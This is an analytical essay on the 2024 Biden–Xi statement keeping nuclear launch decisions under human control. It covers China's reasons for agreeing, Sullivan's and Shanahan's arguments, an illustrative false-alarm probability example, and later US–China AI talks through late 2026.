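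The difference matters because Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, one year and one day before they met in Lima. Read literally, "more than a year" means that negotiations between the two governments began at the Woodside meeting or earlier. "Nearly a year" would put the start shortly afterward, in the winter of 2023–24. Sullivan may also have been counting from his June 2023 speech, which proposed that the five nuclear-weapon states keep a human in the loop, although that speech was not a negotiation with China. The Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks* linked the proposal to restrictions on AI at the time.

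By either figure, the effort began well before the Geneva talks, so the administration brought the nuclear question to its AI dialogue with Beijing rather than discovering it there. If Sullivan's memory is right, the official who would not "prejudge any specifics" in May 2024 was speaking several months into a negotiation on that subject. No document from the time confirms either date, and both figures come from Sullivan, who has an interest in showing that the sentence was hard to get.

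### Why China refused in September and agreed in November

Chinese officials offered little explanation. The embassy in Seoul did not immediately answer a request for comment in September, and neither did the foreign ministry after Lima. Most of the explanations come from Sullivan, who knew the American side of the negotiation, and from Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, who commented as an outsider on the Seoul refusal. Zhao's remarks to the *South China Morning Post* appear in APLN's *Why US-China Rivalry 'Impedes' Global Efforts to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*. He presented his explanations as possibilities and warned that it was "hard to tell" whether China's refusal had much to do with nuclear systems at all.

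Zhao suggested that Beijing might fear pressure to be more open about its nuclear weapons and command system. This is conjecture, but it fits China's silence on the American proposals of November 2023, which *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024) describes. Sullivan similarly wrote that the Chinese are "inherently sceptical" of American ideas for reducing risk. His judgment carries more weight than Zhao's conjecture because he was a participant, but it is still an American reading of Chinese motives.

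The shorter wording would have eased that fear. Promising human control of the decision alone invites far fewer questions about a government's radars, software and communication links than promising human control of every action "informing and executing" it. The Lima text is narrower than Seoul's, and it is a reasonable inference that China agreed to it for that reason, since Dean and Chhabra had both been describing the American position in the narrower form for months.

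Zhao thought China might not want to support a proposition it knew Russia opposed, and Sullivan later confirmed that Russia had opposed similar language in "multilateral bodies". He did not name them, but they probably included the P5, where the State Department had reported no consensus in July 2024. Sullivan added that a bilateral deal would "open daylight" between Moscow and Beijing. It is less clear how much Russia's opposition influenced China. Nothing suggests that Russia had dropped its objection by November, but China went ahead anyway.

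Zhao also thought that China might not want to support a mostly Western-led event hosted by an American ally. That problem didn't arise in Lima, where China wrote the statement with the United States rather than attending as one of a hundred guests. China also avoided the blueprint's other commitments on military AI, which Zhao thought Beijing feared might limit its options later. It instead accepted a single sentence about prudence, which it left out of its main readout.

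Later events give less support to one of Zhao's suggestions, that China might be delaying its participation in international rules to protest American controls on advanced chips. Sullivan had told the Chinese in August that the controls would stay, and Xi was still complaining about them in Lima. If China had been withholding its agreement in protest, it ended up agreeing without winning any concession on chips.

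China's earlier positions made agreement easier. In The Hague in 2023, it had joined the call to action on human responsibility, and according to Harjani, it supported the guiding principles on autonomous weapons that a UN expert group adopted in 2019. Zhao reported that Chinese nuclear experts largely favored keeping AI out of the decision to launch. So Xi did not have to reverse any known doctrine to accept the sentence. But this doesn't explain the timing of the agreement, because all of it was already true in September, when China declined to sign.

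By November, the setting and the length of the text had changed, and Trump had won the US election. Lima was Xi's last meeting with Biden before Trump took office, and the Chinese foreign ministry presented it as a way to keep relations steady through the transition. A sentence that required little of China and pleased the departing president would have served that purpose, though no official on either side has said that it did.

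## The reasons for starting with nuclear weapons, and the objections

The Biden administration never published an argument for taking up nuclear command before other AI risks. Almost all of the argument comes from Jake Sullivan, who made parts of it to reporters in Lima and other parts in interviews and an article after he left office. Any complete account therefore has to be pieced together from separate statements, some made more than a year after the event.

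### Sullivan's case

The first argument for starting with nuclear weapons is that a mistake between nuclear powers could be catastrophic. Sullivan said little about why nuclear weapons should come before other uses of AI, presumably because he thought it obvious. In his January 2026 article, he did describe how an accident might happen: as both armed forces adopt AI, they have less time for decisions, and an automated system could start or escalate a conflict that neither government wants.

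Human control of nuclear weapons also requires neither side to give up anything it wants. Sullivan wrote that it would be "hard to find a reasonable person" in favor of handing them to AI. Neither military had to cancel a program, describe a system or admit an inspector. Limits on AI models would have been much harder to agree on, because both countries want to lead in the technology. In a 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, he called competition a "chronic condition" of the relationship that no grand bargain would end. If he is right, the easiest agreements to reach are those that don't restrict the competition.

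Sullivan treated the agreement as evidence that rivals can agree, and as a base for further work on nuclear risk reduction and AI safety. "You need to start somewhere, basic principles, and build from there", he told reporters in Lima, according to the White House transcript. The agreement covered both subjects, which was convenient for an administration whose arms control talks with China had stopped while its AI channel remained open. In the podcast he called talks on AI risk "a modern version of arms control", in which two countries build up their capabilities while discussing how to manage the dangers.

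### A promise not to do what nobody planned

Biden and Xi had apparently renounced something that neither wanted to do. Sullivan conceded in Lima that nobody was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. John Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, agreed in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), where he found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal procedures for nuclear decisions.

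Sullivan anticipated the complaint in his article, writing that the sentence might look like "diplomatic low-hanging fruit" but that with the Chinese government "there is no such thing". A month later, in an interview on CNN's *Amanpour* (2026), he called it "relatively low-hanging fruit". The two remarks are compatible if the promise required little of the armed forces but was hard for the diplomats to secure, because they had to overcome Chinese suspicion and Russian opposition. The agreement in Lima was evidence that China would make a statement about AI and nuclear weapons with the United States. Because neither country had to give anything up, it was much weaker evidence that either would accept a limit that required a real sacrifice.

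Shanahan offers a better defense in his article, based on timing. He expects that without agreements or norms, states will become more likely to give AI a direct nuclear role. States can renounce such a system more easily before anyone has built it and come to depend on it. He also thinks the mere belief that a rival is reducing human oversight could be destabilizing. A public promise might calm that fear if the other side believes it.

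### What reaches the president

Shanahan worries most about the information leaders receive before they decide. He welcomes the Lima statement but argues that the consensus behind it "overshadows a more complex and less understood challenge," which is that AI in warning, intelligence and planning may give leaders false confidence. He describes the presidents as having agreed on human judgment in the "authorization or execution" of a launch, but the statement covers only the decision, so it leaves out execution too.

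Shanahan describes several ways an error could reach a president. One flawed model could pass its output to others, and officers under extreme time pressure might trust the combined result. The error could also start outside the nuclear system, in a conventional sensor or an intelligence assessment that an analyst drafted with a language model. In that case the president might not know AI had played any part. He wants American leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment that supports nuclear options.

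### A hypothetical false alarm

A president could honor the Lima statement and still make a terrible mistake, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that one in every 100,000 events a warning system examines is a real attack, and that an AI detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless events.

Out of 10 million events, 100 would be attacks, and the detector would catch 99 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms, because 0.1% of the remaining 9,999,900 events is roughly that many. As a formula:

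P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.01

An alarm would therefore be right about 1% of the time. Yet the engineers could truthfully tell the president that the detector classifies 99.9% of events correctly. A president who heard that figure, but not how rare attacks are, might think the alarm was almost certainly right and order a strike. That order would still meet the Lima statement's requirement that a human make the decision.

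The result changes a great deal with the assumptions. Each row below changes one part of the example and leaves the rest alone.

| Change | Chance that the alarm is right |
|---|---|
| None | About 1% |
| A second, equally accurate detector with independent errors also raises the alarm | About 91% |
| A second detector that makes exactly the same errors also raises the alarm | About 1% |
| The detector misfires on 0.001% of harmless events, not 0.1% | About 50% |
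| One event in 1,000 is an attack, not one in 100,000 | About 50% |

A second sensor helps only if its errors are independent of the first's, so the American system looks for evidence from two sensors that rely on different physics. Software that merges the two feeds could weaken that protection if it misreads both in the same way. An officer who confirms whatever the screen shows could also weaken it, even though that officer would count as a human in the loop.

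The last row illustrates Shanahan's point about systems outside NC3. The detector is unchanged, but its alarm is far more credible because an attack was more likely before it sounded. Presidents judge that likelihood partly from intelligence reports, so an AI-written summary that exaggerated an enemy's hostility could make a false alarm more convincing without affecting the warning system.

AI could also make early warning of nuclear attack safer. If only 1% of alarms are right, cutting false alarms a hundredfold would raise that to about 50%, and Shanahan accepts that better early warning could be stabilizing. Biden and Xi would therefore have been wrong to ban AI from early warning altogether. They could still have promised that a person would check each alarm against independent evidence, which would have dealt with much of the danger.

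The practical argument for the narrow wording is that China had declined to sign a broader text in Seoul two months earlier. That was a reason to accept the sentence, but not to stop there, and Shanahan himself calls the agreement an opening move. He also describes how, if AI could reliably find missile submarines and mobile launchers, a country might fear losing its ability to retaliate and be tempted to strike first. No promise about human control would remove that danger, because it would exist even if people made every decision.

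### No definitions, inspectors or signatures

According to the Arms Control Association, as of July 2026 there were no agreed definitions of how AI may be used in nuclear operations, and the major nuclear powers were not discussing how to put the principle into practice. The vocabulary is also disputed. In December 2024, Russia opposed using phrases such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them.

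The statement also lacks formal status. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), points out that neither country made its restraint conditional on the other's. It argues that the two governments negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement, not the policy. Sullivan has since described the result more strongly, telling CNN that the countries had agreed "as a matter of policy" to ensure that AI would never be given the decision to use nuclear weapons. The presidents had only "affirmed the need" for human control.

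MacCarthy and Schonander do not consider the informality a defect. They want future AI talks to consist of "parallel" actions, in which each government does what it already thinks wise and tells the other about it, an idea they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Such a promise needs no inspectors as long as neither side sees an advantage in breaking it. But a government could come to see an advantage in automating, for the reasons the National Security Commission on AI gave in 2021, and the promise would then offer little protection.

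Verification would have been hard to add. Sullivan wrote that inspectors can count missiles and warheads, but that "counting algorithms" and working out everything an algorithm can do are a different problem. If the administration had insisted on inspection in 2024, there would probably have been no statement.

Definitions are a more reasonable request, because officials could compare which steps each side requires a person to take without opening their systems to inspection. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) urged Trump to move the discussion of AI in nuclear operations to working-level experts.

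### Time not spent on other risks

The two governments appear to have held only one round of AI talks under Biden, and Sullivan has said that the nuclear sentence took about a year to negotiate. They reached no comparable agreement on AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control over AI systems. Sullivan's list of dangers for the next talks includes terrorists using AI to design pathogens, AI-driven trading that crashes a market, and a powerful system that pursues aims its makers did not intend. MacCarthy and Schonander would begin with cyberattacks, AI help with making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable AI systems. Their priorities lend some support to blaming the Lima statement for the lack of progress on these subjects, though they do not blame it themselves.

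There is little evidence that the nuclear issue crowded out the others, and another year spent on biological risks might have produced nothing. American officials had gone to Geneva with a broad agenda. MacCarthy and Schonander attribute the poor result to a mismatch between the delegations. They say the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted into politics and trade. Sullivan was more positive, writing that the two sides did identify critical areas of risk that needed more work.

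The subjects also overlap, because a single event could be a cyber incident, a loss of control and a nuclear crisis at once. In September 2026, American and Chinese security experts in a dialogue that informs official discussions warned that an AI system might disrupt one side's nuclear command network or start a military cyberattack. Washington or Beijing might then have only minutes to judge whether the other government was responsible, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Under the Lima statement, a person would still decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but would have no quick way to ask the other side what had happened.

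The experts proposed placing nuclear systems off limits, requiring human control over consequential cyberattacks, and opening a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*.

### Whether the principle survived

If the sentence was a foundation, as Sullivan claimed, both governments should have kept to the principle and then agreed on something more specific. They have largely kept to the principle, at least in public. In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, China called it "essential" that humans take "the ultimate responsibility" and that "all relevant weapons systems" remain under human control, according to the Arms Control Association. This wording covers more weapons than the Lima statement does, but it is less exact about nuclear use, because a person can be responsible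 for a decision without having made it.

The Chinese defense ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, repeated the point about weapon systems in March 2026, according to Xinhua's *'Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications'* (2026). He was answering a question about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, so he may have been partly criticizing Washington.

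The Trump administration reaffirmed the broader American pledge in its May 2026 report for the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference. Russia said in its own report that human judgment plays "a decisive role" in the field of nuclear weapons. India had told the Conference on Disarmament in February that nuclear decisions would remain under human control. The Lima agreement may have encouraged these statements, but the three Western nuclear powers had made theirs two years before it.

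The United States and China were less willing to support the principle in texts that other countries had helped to write. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, on the risks of AI in NC3, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States voted against it and China abstained. The American vote probably was not a rejection of human control, since Washington restated its own pledge five months later. But the resolution covered the whole command system, which the Lima statement had left out.

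Governments met in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026 for the third international summit on military AI. The United States and China both declined to join its declaration, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. At the previous summit, in Seoul in 2024, China had declined but the United States had endorsed the declaration. The two countries' positions were closer in 2026 only because the United States had also declined.

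### What restarted the talks

The two countries were slow to move beyond the principle they agreed on in Lima. China raised AI as a general area for cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but according to CNAS, no further discussions had taken place by early May 2026, nearly eighteen months after Lima.

The talks resumed after Trump visited Beijing that month. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that the presidents had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. In MacCarthy and Schonander's account, a cyber danger led the governments to resume talking. They trace the turning point to 7 April, when the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in software. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the purpose was to keep such models away from "nonstate actors". This account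 counts against the foundation claim and supports the view that cyber risks should have come first.

The next summit came closer to what Sullivan had wanted. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments announced plans to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Sullivan had proposed crisis channels among the five nuclear-weapon states in 2023, and the experts had suggested an AI hotline about a week before the summit. A working channel would help most when a leader has an alarm and little time to find out whether it is real, a situation the Lima statement does not address. But the governments had only agreed to establish the channel, and CBS News reported no major breakthroughs.

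The presidents also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", and the next exchange in their new dialogue was due by November, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that Xi had urged safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs. Within about a week, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, 2026). It is unclear how he reconciled this with the dialogue he had just agreed to.

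Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If his account is accurate, the presidents extended the idea behind the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to all major military action. But the wording is looser, because a person can be "involved" in an operation without controlling the decision to launch it.

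China's published account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no understanding on military AI, though in it Xi calls on both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". In Lima, by contrast, both governments published the same sentence about nuclear weapons. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how the Shenzhen understanding will work.

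Traditional arms control has weakened further. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor, and that year's Non-Proliferation Treaty conference ended without agreement on an outcome document. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Trump called China's nuclear buildup "hot and heavy", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says* (2026).

*Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, suggests that agreements on AI in the nuclear domain might still have better prospects than agreements on other AI or nuclear issues. The researchers are launching a project to look for such measures, so this is a starting hypothesis and not yet a finding. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
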